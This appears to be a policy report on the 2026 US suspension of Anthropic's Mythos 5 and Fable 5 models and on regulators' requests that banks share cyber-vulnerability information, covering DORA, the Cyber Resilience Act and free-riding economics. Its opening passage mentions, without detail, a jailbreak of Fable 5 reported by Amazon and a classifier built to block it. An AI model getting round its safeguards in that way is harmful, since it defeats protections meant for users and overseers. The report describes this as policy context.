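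Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Older and less capable models also found them, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

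Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, but some kept the older Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's order did not explicitly mention. Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed that they still had access to Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The Board's report therefore overstates the disruption by calling Glasswing "effectively halted".

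National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reported that a spokesperson said Anthropic's invitation to ENISA no longer stood. Anthropic had trusted the agency enough to invite it, and nobody had suggested that ENISA had since become less trustworthy, so nationality seems to have outweighed trust. Anthropic appeared to be judging each organisation separately in light of the export rules, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, but Anthropic did not explain its criteria.

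Under the new limits, access also differed among employees of the same company. JPMorgan Chase cut off access for staff in Hong Kong, according to *Anthropic's AI Mythos* from heise online. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's two newest models.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

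On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. But when Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's American and foreign partners.

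### What the directive said, and what is only reported

Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which Bloomberg published, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world (Bloomberg text in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It did not order the company to cut off Americans. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

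The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter's licence requirement names Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Elsewhere, the letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which may have added to the confusion about Mythos Preview.

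The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk but did not say what such users might do with the models, or why he acted that day.

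The account of the jailbreak comes from other sources. Anthropic at first said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and later identified Amazon's report as the cause. Axios reported the administration's version, in which Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic did not mention such a complaint in its own timeline. There are also reports of a link to China, but what part it played remains unclear, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

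Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to do this. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that existing law did not give it that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

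The government could reply that access can give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of answers. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because the export rules do not count the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to restrict all foreigners. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

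### The government's continuing role

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. In an executive order of 2 June, he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They would also set the threshold at which a model became a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

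Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing such a model. The framework would include a 30-day review period, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create a licensing requirement for AI models. Lutnick nevertheless imposed a licensing requirement under older export law.

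OpenAI also changed its plans that month. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of partners on 26 June, and told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The request was not an order, but the government made it while Lutnick was still keeping a competitor's main product off the market.

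Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, which ended the licence requirement and left promises from Anthropic in its place. The company agreed to give designated officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also agreed to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers towards a voluntary industry standard. It set no end date for these commitments.

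Kutler and Weldon report that by early July, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review their models, and that the government was pressing Meta to do the same.

None of these promises gives officials a formal veto over who may use a model. But Lutnick had shown how quickly the government could cut off foreign users, and though he withdrew his letter, he could write another. A European bank that wants a restricted American model therefore needs the developer to choose it and the US government not to object. In June, neither had published rules that would have let the bank predict whether it would get access.

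### A proposal for public criteria

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, has proposed public rules for deciding who gets a powerful AI model early. The proposal, Responsible Advanced Access, follows the example of coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Before that practice became normal, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, and software companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed. Agreed rules gave companies time to fix flaws and protected researchers who reported them in good faith.

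They see several dangers in leaving the decision to each developer. No developer knows all the technology that different industries use, so each will overlook some industries. Organizations left out cannot tell whether the developer considered them too risky or unimportant, or whether they just lacked connections, and they may lose customers to competitors that got in. Developers may also release new abilities faster than defenders can absorb them.

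The concern about overlooked industries applied to Glasswing. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well. All four authors work for Comcast, so their own industry, communications, was among those poorly represented.

Under the proposal, a public framework would set out who is eligible and how to apply. Eligibility would depend on how much harm a disruption at the organisation would cause, or on whether its technology made it especially likely to produce useful findings. The framework would also specify the order in which access widens, who coordinates it, and what happens to those who misuse the model. In return, participants would have to keep the model secure, test in a structured way and promptly share lessons with their peers. The proposal does not treat a new licensing law as necessary, but it suggests that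 governments may need to help with the cost.

Under such rules, a European bank would have learned why it was not in the first group, but it might still have been left out. The proposed coordinators are American, and the proposal presents the issue partly as a race between the United States and China. Voluntary rules would not have stopped Lutnick's letter. Anthropic wants a law under which the government could block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. That would give developers and their customers more certainty, but European banks would still depend on a foreign government's decision.

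The European Systemic Risk Board suggests that the EU's AI Act could address some of the Board's concerns, because the Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. It is less clear how the Act could help a bank that wants a model its developer has chosen not to offer in Europe.

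## What regulators ask firms to share

The ECB could ask banks that had Anthropic's model to share what they learned, but it could not give European banks access that Anthropic had not offered them. It was one of many authorities that asked financial firms about AI and cyber risk in 2026. Most asked how banks were preparing or told them what to demand from their suppliers. They much less often asked rival banks to share information with each other, which the main EU law on the subject permits but does not require.

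### Duties, expectations and informal requests

A legal duty comes from a law, or from a binding decision an authority makes under one. For EU banks, the main law on computer risks is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). Under DORA, for example, a bank must report major computer incidents to its supervisor. If it does not, the authorities can order it to comply and can penalise it.

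A supervisory expectation leaves the bank more choice, because the bank may be able to satisfy the existing rules in another way. Ignoring the expectation is not necessarily illegal, but it can lead to closer scrutiny and to a specific demand on that bank. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, said in November that the ECB monitors a bank more closely and takes stronger measures as the bank's failings become more serious, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). During 2026 the ECB imposed new "qualitative measures" on 78 banks, which require a bank to correct a weakness rather than hold more capital. About 12% of the measures dealt with operational risk, which includes cyberattacks, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026).

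A bank can turn down an informal request without breaking any rule, though it may hesitate to refuse an authority that inspects it. Supervisors also publish good practices, which aren't legally binding either. In his June speech, Elderson said that a bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of the ECB's good practices, provided it does something else that suits its risks better.

### The ECB's meeting of 26 May

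The ECB's appeal to US banks was informal. The Financial Times reported the planned meeting on Sunday 24 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026). The meeting took place two days later. Buch (2026) confirmed the date in a letter to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament who had asked about the risks of advanced AI.

The ECB often holds scheduled meetings with banks but rarely calls one at short notice about a single issue, according to the Financial Times. Before the meeting, Elderson said it was "unfortunate" that European banks had no access to Mythos. He hoped the US banks attending would share lessons from testing it, but said lack of access was no excuse for inaction, because criminals might soon have the same technology.

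He had little power to insist. The ECB supervises JPMorgan Chase's subsidiary in the euro area but not the parent company in New York, so even a formal order might not have reached the people testing the model. As a launch partner of Project Glasswing, JPMorgan was already supposed to share what it learned with the wider industry, but that commitment did not entitle a bank in Milan to any particular finding or set a deadline for sharing it.

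It is unclear whether the US banks passed on any lessons. A week after the meeting, Elderson said only that the banks had discussed what frontier AI meant for their resilience and what they should do about it. Buch described the event as a chance to raise awareness, share good practices and discuss priorities. Neither mentioned a contribution from the banks that had used Mythos.

Elderson announced that the ECB would write to the chief executives of all the banks it supervises directly and follow up with each bank individually. The ECB also encouraged banks to rehearse an AI-driven attack, using a scenario from the EU Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework, which European authorities use to plan their joint response to a major cyber incident. Banks that have never had access to a restricted model can still use the rehearsal to find gaps in their preparations.

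### The letter of 7 July

In July the ECB asked the chief executives of about 110 banks for a plan of action by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each bank was to send its plan to its joint supervisory team, the group of ECB and national officials that oversees the bank. The plan had to include concrete measures, the resources for them, who would be responsible and when the work would be done.

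In the short term, Buch wanted banks to install patches faster, get better at detecting attacks, and check that they were managing their suppliers properly. Their first priority was to protect systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. For the longer term, she asked them to replace outdated technology, prepare to recover from attacks, and improve how they share information.

An annex to the letter lists four kinds of information that banks might exchange: vulnerabilities, threat intelligence, defensive strategies and remediation approaches. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as their methods and the traces they leave. A defensive strategy might be a way of dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. A remediation approach might be a way to test and install an urgent patch without interrupting payments.

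Vulnerabilities are the most sensitive of the four, because a bank may learn of a flaw before anyone has a patch for it. Buch asked for the exchange to be secure and to use existing trusted arrangements, so banks did not need to wait for the ECB to build a new system. She did not say when a bank should tell its peers about an unpatched flaw, or how much detail it should give.

The plan is a supervisory expectation with a deadline, and it should cover information sharing, among other areas. But Buch offered the specific actions in the annex "for consideration", and wrote only that secure exchange of sensitive information "can support collective resilience". A bank that already belonged to a sharing group could reasonably tell the ECB that its membership was enough. Buch did not mention Mythos in the letter or ask banks that have a restricted model to help those without one.

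The ECB had not planned any penalties for banks that failed to comply, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). But it could use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it found shortcomings. Banks with unresolved problems from earlier inspections are in a weaker position, because the ECB has already told them what to correct. Buch asked banks to fix these problems without delay. In 2024, the ECB tested how well 109 banks could handle a serious cyberattack, and by June 2026 they had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings, according to Elderson.

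The letter applies only to "significant institutions", the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. National authorities supervise smaller banks. The law-firm briefing *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (Mondaq, 2026) predicted that authorities such as Germany's BaFin would make similar demands of them.

### After the October deadline

The ECB said it would discuss each plan with the bank and then compare all the plans to identify common problems. It promised to share its conclusions with the banks and to hold more workshops if needed. A bank might then learn from the ECB that many others had trouble patching a certain kind of system, without learning which banks they were. These general lessons would come too late to help with a flaw that attackers were already using.

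Evidence from outside the plans suggests that banks still have a lot to do. Shortly before the deadline, a person familiar with supervisors' thinking told Reuters that significant gaps remained at some firms, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In the results of its annual review, published on 19 November, the ECB found deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier risk management, and technology controls at 92% of the banks it supervises, according to Europa Press. That figure includes banks with only minor deficiencies, however, and does not measure the quality of the October plans.

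For 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans inspections of banks' cybersecurity and outside providers, simulated attacks under DORA, and further analysis of AI-driven threats. A bank with a weak plan may therefore face consequences later, when inspectors can compare its promises with its systems.

### What other regulators have asked for

British authorities have been less prescriptive. In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wanted boards to understand the risks and firms to fix more flaws faster, but said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. A British firm that ignored the statement could still breach existing rules on operational resilience, which apply to the same weaknesses.

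The statement includes no request for firms to tell each other about flaws. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, showed more interest in sharing when reporters asked him about the ECB's letter on 7 July. He called the ECB's warning "sensible" but did not want to issue "edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He preferred to get people in a room to work out how to share their understanding of the vulnerabilities they found. He did not set a deadline or say which details firms should disclose.

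Around the end of August, Bailey wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies. He called on financial firms and their technology providers to prepare for attacks that disrupt several firms at once, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. The FCA warned on 2 September that frontier AI was exposing existing weaknesses in firms' defences. By October, British supervisors were asking banks to use frontier AI to find flaws and speed up patching, but they still planned to work with the industry and had no plans for new requirements, according to Khaleej Times.

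The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) sent two letters on 21 May, one on frontier AI and the other on periods of heightened cyber threat. The letters do not create new legal requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). But firms already have a legal duty to assess their cyber risks, and the DFS advised them to update those assessments to account for AI. The law firm warns that the DFS often follows such guidance with targeted enforcement, and may ask a firm how it considered the advice.

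The DFS also regulates the New York branches of foreign banks. A large German bank with a branch in Manhattan may therefore have to explain its preparations to both the ECB and the DFS. The firm's summary of the letters includes advice to study threat intelligence and work with suppliers, but no recommendation to tell rival banks about flaws.

In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked banks whether they used Chinese-developed models, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and how they could shut those agents down. The agencies were still gathering information in October and had not yet told banks what to do, according to Khaleej Times. In July, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman had argued for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI, CNA reported.

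In Australia, the banking regulator APRA said in April that it was sharing "insights and intelligence" on AI with other regulators, government agencies and the firms it oversees, according to Information Age. In that statement, APRA did not ask banks to share anything with each other. ASIC, which regulates companies and financial services, told firms to stay "on the front foot" so that weak controls did not put customers at risk. In late August, Australian regulators warned that attackers could now find and exploit in minutes some flaws that might once have taken experts months to find, according to Pinsent Masons.

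Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory similar to the New York letters, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Buch listed it among international guidance for euro-area banks, along with texts from Britain, Canada and Australia. A bank that operates in several countries can therefore expect much the same technical advice in each, but different consequences for ignoring it.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | What is to be shared | With whom | Binding? |
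|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, main request | 7 July | A plan for dealing with AI-enabled attacks | The bank's ECB supervisors | Supervisory expectation, due 31 October |
| ECB, annex | 7 July | Vulnerabilities, threat intelligence, defensive strategies and remediation approaches | Other institutions, through trusted arrangements | No, offered for consideration |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | May | | | No new expectations, but existing rules apply |
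| New York DFS | 21 May | The firm's requirements for security and fixing flaws | Suppliers | Guidance, with no new legal requirements |
| APRA | April | Insights and intelligence on AI, including from APRA itself | Regulators, government agencies and regulated firms | No, a description of APRA's work |
| US federal banking agencies | Reported in October | Answers about AI agents, Chinese-developed models and controls | The agencies | Inquiries, with no prescribed measures yet |

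*Requests by financial authorities about AI and cyber risk. Empty cells mean that the authorities did not ask for information to be shared.*

### What banks are to ask their suppliers

Regulators are more specific about suppliers than about peers. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that about one-fifth of the major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. Malicious actions accounted for a relatively small share, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used product could reach many banks through it.

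A bank first needs to know what it depends on. Buch asked banks to identify their technology, including other companies' software and open-source components. British authorities want firms to be able to identify and monitor the outside applications, libraries and services in their networks. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. A bank may have libraries it never chose, because they came inside programs it bought. Without an inventory, the bank could hear about a flaw in a library and not realise that its own payment system used that library.

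Euro-area supervisors have also asked banks to map how they and their providers use AI, according to Khaleej Times. They want banks to know which dependencies matter most and to be able to switch systems off and restart them safely. This also applies to restricted models. The June suspension of Mythos 5 showed that a bank could lose access to a security tool within hours, through no fault of its own.

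Buch expects banks to understand whether their suppliers are ready for faster disclosure and patching. A bank might ask a supplier how long its last ten urgent fixes took and whether it has enough engineers to handle several at once. The answers would be much more useful than a promise to patch "promptly". The New York DFS also advises firms to check outside code themselves.

Firms can write these demands into their contracts with suppliers. Buch wants contracts and service agreements to reflect the need for fast, risk-based fixes that do not make systems unstable. Service agreements set measurable standards, such as how soon a provider must respond to a problem. The DFS advises firms to tell suppliers exactly what security and patching the firms require. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that suppliers are not directly subject to the DFS's cybersecurity regulation, but a contract with a bank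 can impose similar obligations on them.

A contract helps most when the bank has bargaining power. A large bank can probably negotiate patching times with a small software company, but a small bank is unlikely to get a global cloud provider to change its standard terms. Volunteers who maintain an open-source program may have no contract with the bank. In that case the bank may have to help with the repair, pay someone else to do it, or stop using the program.

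Suppliers can also make a bank safer. According to CNA, the ECB noted in November that a bank may gain by outsourcing because large providers often have access to powerful restricted models and the experts to use them. But most of these providers are based outside the EU. A European bank that relies on them benefits indirectly from models it cannot use itself, but becomes more dependent on foreign companies.

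Buch holds banks "fully accountable" for the risks of services they outsource. If a cloud provider is slow to fix a flaw, the ECB will still ask the bank why it had no protection or alternative.

### The channels for sharing

Banks already have several ways to exchange warnings. One is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), an international membership organisation for financial firms. Its members can report an attack or a suspicious pattern so that others can look for it in their own systems. Buch referred banks to two FS-ISAC advisories, one on preparing for AI tools that find flaws and the other on what such tools mean for dealings with suppliers.

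In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) brings financial firms together with the authorities. The May joint statement says the authorities use it to work with the industry on frontier AI. CMORG held a webinar on reducing the risks on 14 May and published guidance for firms in June. This fits Bailey's preference for resolving issues through direct discussion, though general guidance is far less sensitive than a bank's list of unpatched flaws.

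National computer security incident response teams, usually called CSIRTs or CERTs, collect reports of attacks and flaws from many sectors, warn organisations at risk, and can help coordinate repairs. A CSIRT can warn a hospital and a power company about the same flaw that threatens a bank, which a group of financial firms is less able to do. Buch told banks that these teams might have further threat intelligence and guidance.

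Many who share information use the Traffic Light Protocol to control where it goes next. The protocol is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Information marked RED is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share AMBER information with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know it, while AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. Recipients may share GREEN information within their wider professional community but not publicly. Anyone may pass on information marked CLEAR, the label CMORG gave its June guidance.

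Suppose a bank discovers an unpatched flaw in payment software and warns a few other banks that use it. It could label the details RED until the supplier has a fix, and share a general lesson about scanning that type of software as GREEN. The labels can also delay telling the supplier. A bank that receives AMBER information about a supplier's product may need the sender's permission to tell the supplier, which is not necessarily the bank's client. The sender can avoid this delay by contacting the supplier first.

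The protocol depends on trust. It does not encrypt messages or make forwarding them a crime. Someone who ignores a label may lose the group's trust and stop receiving warnings, but the group cannot get the information back. Companies that want a legal remedy also need a confidentiality agreement.

### DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 45 of DORA, financial firms *may* share information with each other about cyber threats, including attackers' methods, signs that a system has been compromised, and security alerts. They must do so within trusted communities and under arrangements that protect confidential information, personal data and fair competition. These arrangements set conditions for joining and can involve public authorities and technology suppliers. A firm must tell its supervisor when it joins or leaves an arrangement.

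A bank that keeps its Mythos findings from its rivals does not break Article 45. A bank that wants to share but worries about rules on secrecy or collusion can take some comfort from the article, under which such exchanges are a legitimate way to improve resilience. It still has to be careful about what it sends. A warning that a certain program is under attack is easier to justify under competition law than a discussion of which supplier all the banks should use.

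DORA is stricter about incidents. Under Article 19, a bank must report major computer incidents to its supervisor, but it may choose whether to report a significant threat that has not yet caused one. A flaw that a model finds during a routine scan is not in itself an incident. Article 14 requires banks to have plans for telling clients, counterparties and, where appropriate, the public about major incidents or vulnerabilities. It calls for "responsible disclosure", which lets banks consider whether publishing details would help attackers.

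The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, covers companies that make software and connected devices for the EU market. Most financial firms will encounter it through their suppliers, though a bank may count as a manufacturer of software it provides to customers, such as an app. Under the adopted text, reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most other obligations start on 11 December 2027.

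The reporting duty applies when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. The manufacturer must send an early warning to the responsible CSIRT and to ENISA within 24 hours, and fuller information within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. In exceptional cases, the CSIRT can for security reasons delay passing the report to its counterparts in other countries.

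This duty covers far fewer flaws than models like Mythos find. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in a company's product that nobody is exploiting, the 24-hour deadline does not apply. Once the remaining obligations take effect, however, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. Coordinated disclosure to suppliers, now largely voluntary, will then become a legal duty for many software companies. The Act does not require the manufacturer to tell its competitors.

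### The industry's reply

Large banks have asked the authorities to change some of these rules. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks active in the capital markets, wrote to the ECB on 26 May, the day of the meeting. In *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME welcomed the ECB's earlier offer to consider temporary relief from some supervisory work. It wanted the ECB to cancel its questionnaire on technology risks and delay inspections and simulated attacks, so that specialists could spend their time fixing flaws.

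The ECB granted part of this request in July. It postponed the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider changes to inspections and other supervisory work case by case. It also added a new task, the action plan, which needed many of the same specialists. The plan may still be a better use of their time if it leads to faster patching.

AFME also asked supervisors to accept more disruption, because installing a patch can mean taking a service offline, and a bank that patches more often may exceed its own limits on downtime. It wanted supervisors to tell banks privately that they would allow this, because a public announcement might undermine confidence. Customers may prefer an hour without online banking to a serious attack, but frequent outages would harm people who need to make payments.

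AFME objected most strongly to requests for information about flaws, which it called some of the most sensitive data that firms hold. It asked supervisors to limit their requests to aggregate figures. A supervisor might learn, for example, how many critical flaws a bank had and how long it took to fix them, without learning where they were. That would reduce the damage if someone broke into the supervisor's systems, and AFME also asked the ECB for greater assurance that its systems were secure. But if ten banks each reported one critical flaw, the ECB could not tell from aggregate figures whether they had ten separate problems or all depended on the same faulty product.

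AFME wanted the law to let firms patch a flaw before disclosing any information about it, "even to a regulator or CSIRT". It also wanted to reverse the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to notify customers. AFME argued that lawmakers had expected disclosure to be rare, but AI may lead attackers to exploit flaws much more often. Frequent notices could worry customers even when no attacker had stolen data or disrupted a service.

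The first demand is hard to reconcile with the Act's 24-hour deadline, which applies only when someone is already exploiting the flaw. At least one attacker then knows about it, even if the firm keeps quiet. A CSIRT that was told quickly could warn other organisations to watch for attacks or disconnect the affected product. AFME's argument is stronger for flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting, and for public notices with enough detail to help an attacker, though an early warning can leave out such detail.

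AFME also wanted the ECB to use its "supervisory reach" over the companies banks depend on, especially market infrastructure providers and the technology suppliers that DORA treats as critical. This would help where a bank has too little bargaining power to change a supplier's behaviour. A single authority can ask a cloud company about its patching on behalf of every bank that uses it, so the company has to answer only once.

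DORA partly provides for this, but it does not put the ECB in charge. Each critical technology supplier has a lead overseer, which is one of the three EU authorities responsible for banking, insurance or securities markets. The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier does not address the risks, banks' supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or stop using the service. This could be very disruptive for a bank that has no replacement.

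Many smaller suppliers and open-source projects are not on the list of critical providers, so banks would still have to deal with them directly. AFME also asked the ECB to work with other authorities on the security of energy, telecommunications, water and transport. A bank cannot patch its electricity supplier's systems, and a financial supervisor has no direct power over them.

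## The argument that firms should share with rivals and suppliers

A bank that has paid to find a flaw gives something away when it tells a competitor. Supervisors who ask for this, as the ECB did in May, need to show that other banks and their customers gain more than the finder loses. The argument has six steps:

1. Firms in the same sector run much of the same software and depend on the same suppliers.
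2. A flaw that one firm finds is therefore likely to endanger others.
3. A failure at one firm can spread to others.
4. Attackers may soon find the same flaw.
5. A firm that considers only its own interest shares less than would be good for all.
6. A supervisor therefore has reason to ask firms to share more.

### Shared software and a firm's own code

Many banks use the same few programs to sign up customers, check identities and handle transactions, according to iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks*. In August, for example, the New York Department of Financial Services acknowledged that a flaw in one vendor's software had affected some of the companies it oversees, according to Pape (2026), *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*.

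CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* cites a source at a large bank who told Reuters that Mythos finds flaws in both open-source and proprietary code. A flaw in a widely used library endangers many banks, so finding it matters to all of them, while a flaw in a bank's own program mostly endangers that bank.

Many flaws fall between these extremes. Two banks may run the same login system, but only one may have left its administration page open to the internet. In a blog post, *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board*, the US bank SouthState says that many of Mythos's findings concern connections between systems, or weaknesses at partners such as the core providers that run a bank's main account systems. This is the bank's impression rather than a count. Reuters' sources spoke of several hundred to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity,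 but did not say how many were in shared products. The second step of the argument is therefore sound for shared components, but nobody outside the banks can tell what proportion of the findings it covers.

A bank may also not know who else uses a faulty component. DORA requires most EU financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the European Systemic Risk Board warns that these registers may miss components further down the supply chain. The maker of a software library can often reach its users more easily than a bank that finds a flaw in it.

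### How trouble spreads, and how soon attackers may catch up

Trouble at one bank can also harm banks that never had the flaw. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, cites International Monetary Fund analysis suggesting that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain funding, raise doubts about solvency and disrupt markets.

The Board acknowledges that most cyber incidents in finance have stayed within one institution, but it expects this to change because automated attacks are cheaper and easier to coordinate. It worries most about market infrastructure such as settlement systems, which banks cannot easily replace. The danger of contagion is therefore a strong reason to share information about flaws that affect a settlement system or a very large bank, and a weaker reason when they affect a small lender with few connections.

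The claim that attackers will soon find the same flaw is partly a forecast. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) notes that research by RAND, a US policy institute, found that unknown flaws can survive for years. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is an extreme case. But those flaws survived when searching for them required scarce experts. If other companies match Mythos Preview as quickly as Anthropic expects, a bank should not count on a flaw staying hidden just because it has so far.

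Even if firms perfectly shared what they know about software flaws, attackers would still have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite the telecoms company Verizon, which found that attackers first got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches and with misused login details in 22%.

### The weakest firm and the strongest

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* showed that the effect of one firm's effort on everyone's safety depends on how the efforts combine. He compared the possibilities to defending a city. If the city has one wall, the wall's strength may depend on the total work of all the builders (*total effort*). If attackers can come over the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the least diligent builder (*weakest link*). If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters (*best shot*).

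In Varian's model, two firms choose how much effort to make, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Firm *i* gains *vᵢ* if the system works and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

where *P* is the chance that the system works. *F* is the sum of the two efforts in the total-effort case, the smaller of them in the weakest-link case, and the larger in the best-shot case. More effort raises *P*, but each extra unit helps less than the last.

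In the total-effort case, the firm that gains more per dollar of effort does all the work. Once it has done as much as it wants, the other firm has no reason to add anything and *free rides*, benefiting without contributing. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, neither firm gains by doing more than the other, so the firm with the lower benefit per dollar sets the level of effort for both.

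Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a large bank and a small bank each value a working system at 10. A unit of effort costs the large bank 1 and the small bank 5. The system works with probability 1 − *e*^(−*F*).

| How efforts combine | Each bank chooses for itself | Best for the two banks together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort or best shot | 90% | 95% |
| Weakest link | 50% | 70% |

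*Chance that the system works in this example.*

Searching for flaws in a shared library is close to a best-shot problem, since one good search can be enough for everyone and a small bank would waste effort by repeating it. But a large bank that weighs only its own losses searches less than would be best for both. Installing patches is closer to a weakest-link problem when an intruder in one bank can reach others. The small bank then limits the others' security because protection costs it more. If the large bank's help cut that cost from 5 to 2.5, the small bank would choose enough effort for the system to work 75% of the time instead of 50%. This is perhaps the best reason for a large bank to help a competitor.

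Varian found that when firms have different costs, adding firms makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both a very efficient defender and a very inefficient one.

He also compared ways of making firms take more care. In the total-effort case, the firm that can prevent failure at the lowest cost should bear the others' losses from a failure. In the weakest-link case, he found that this rule generally fails. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays for others' losses only if it took less care than a set standard, works better. A supervisor's time limit for installing urgent patches could have a similar effect, because each bank would have less reason to fear that another bank's carelessness would waste its own effort.

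### Why firms may share too little

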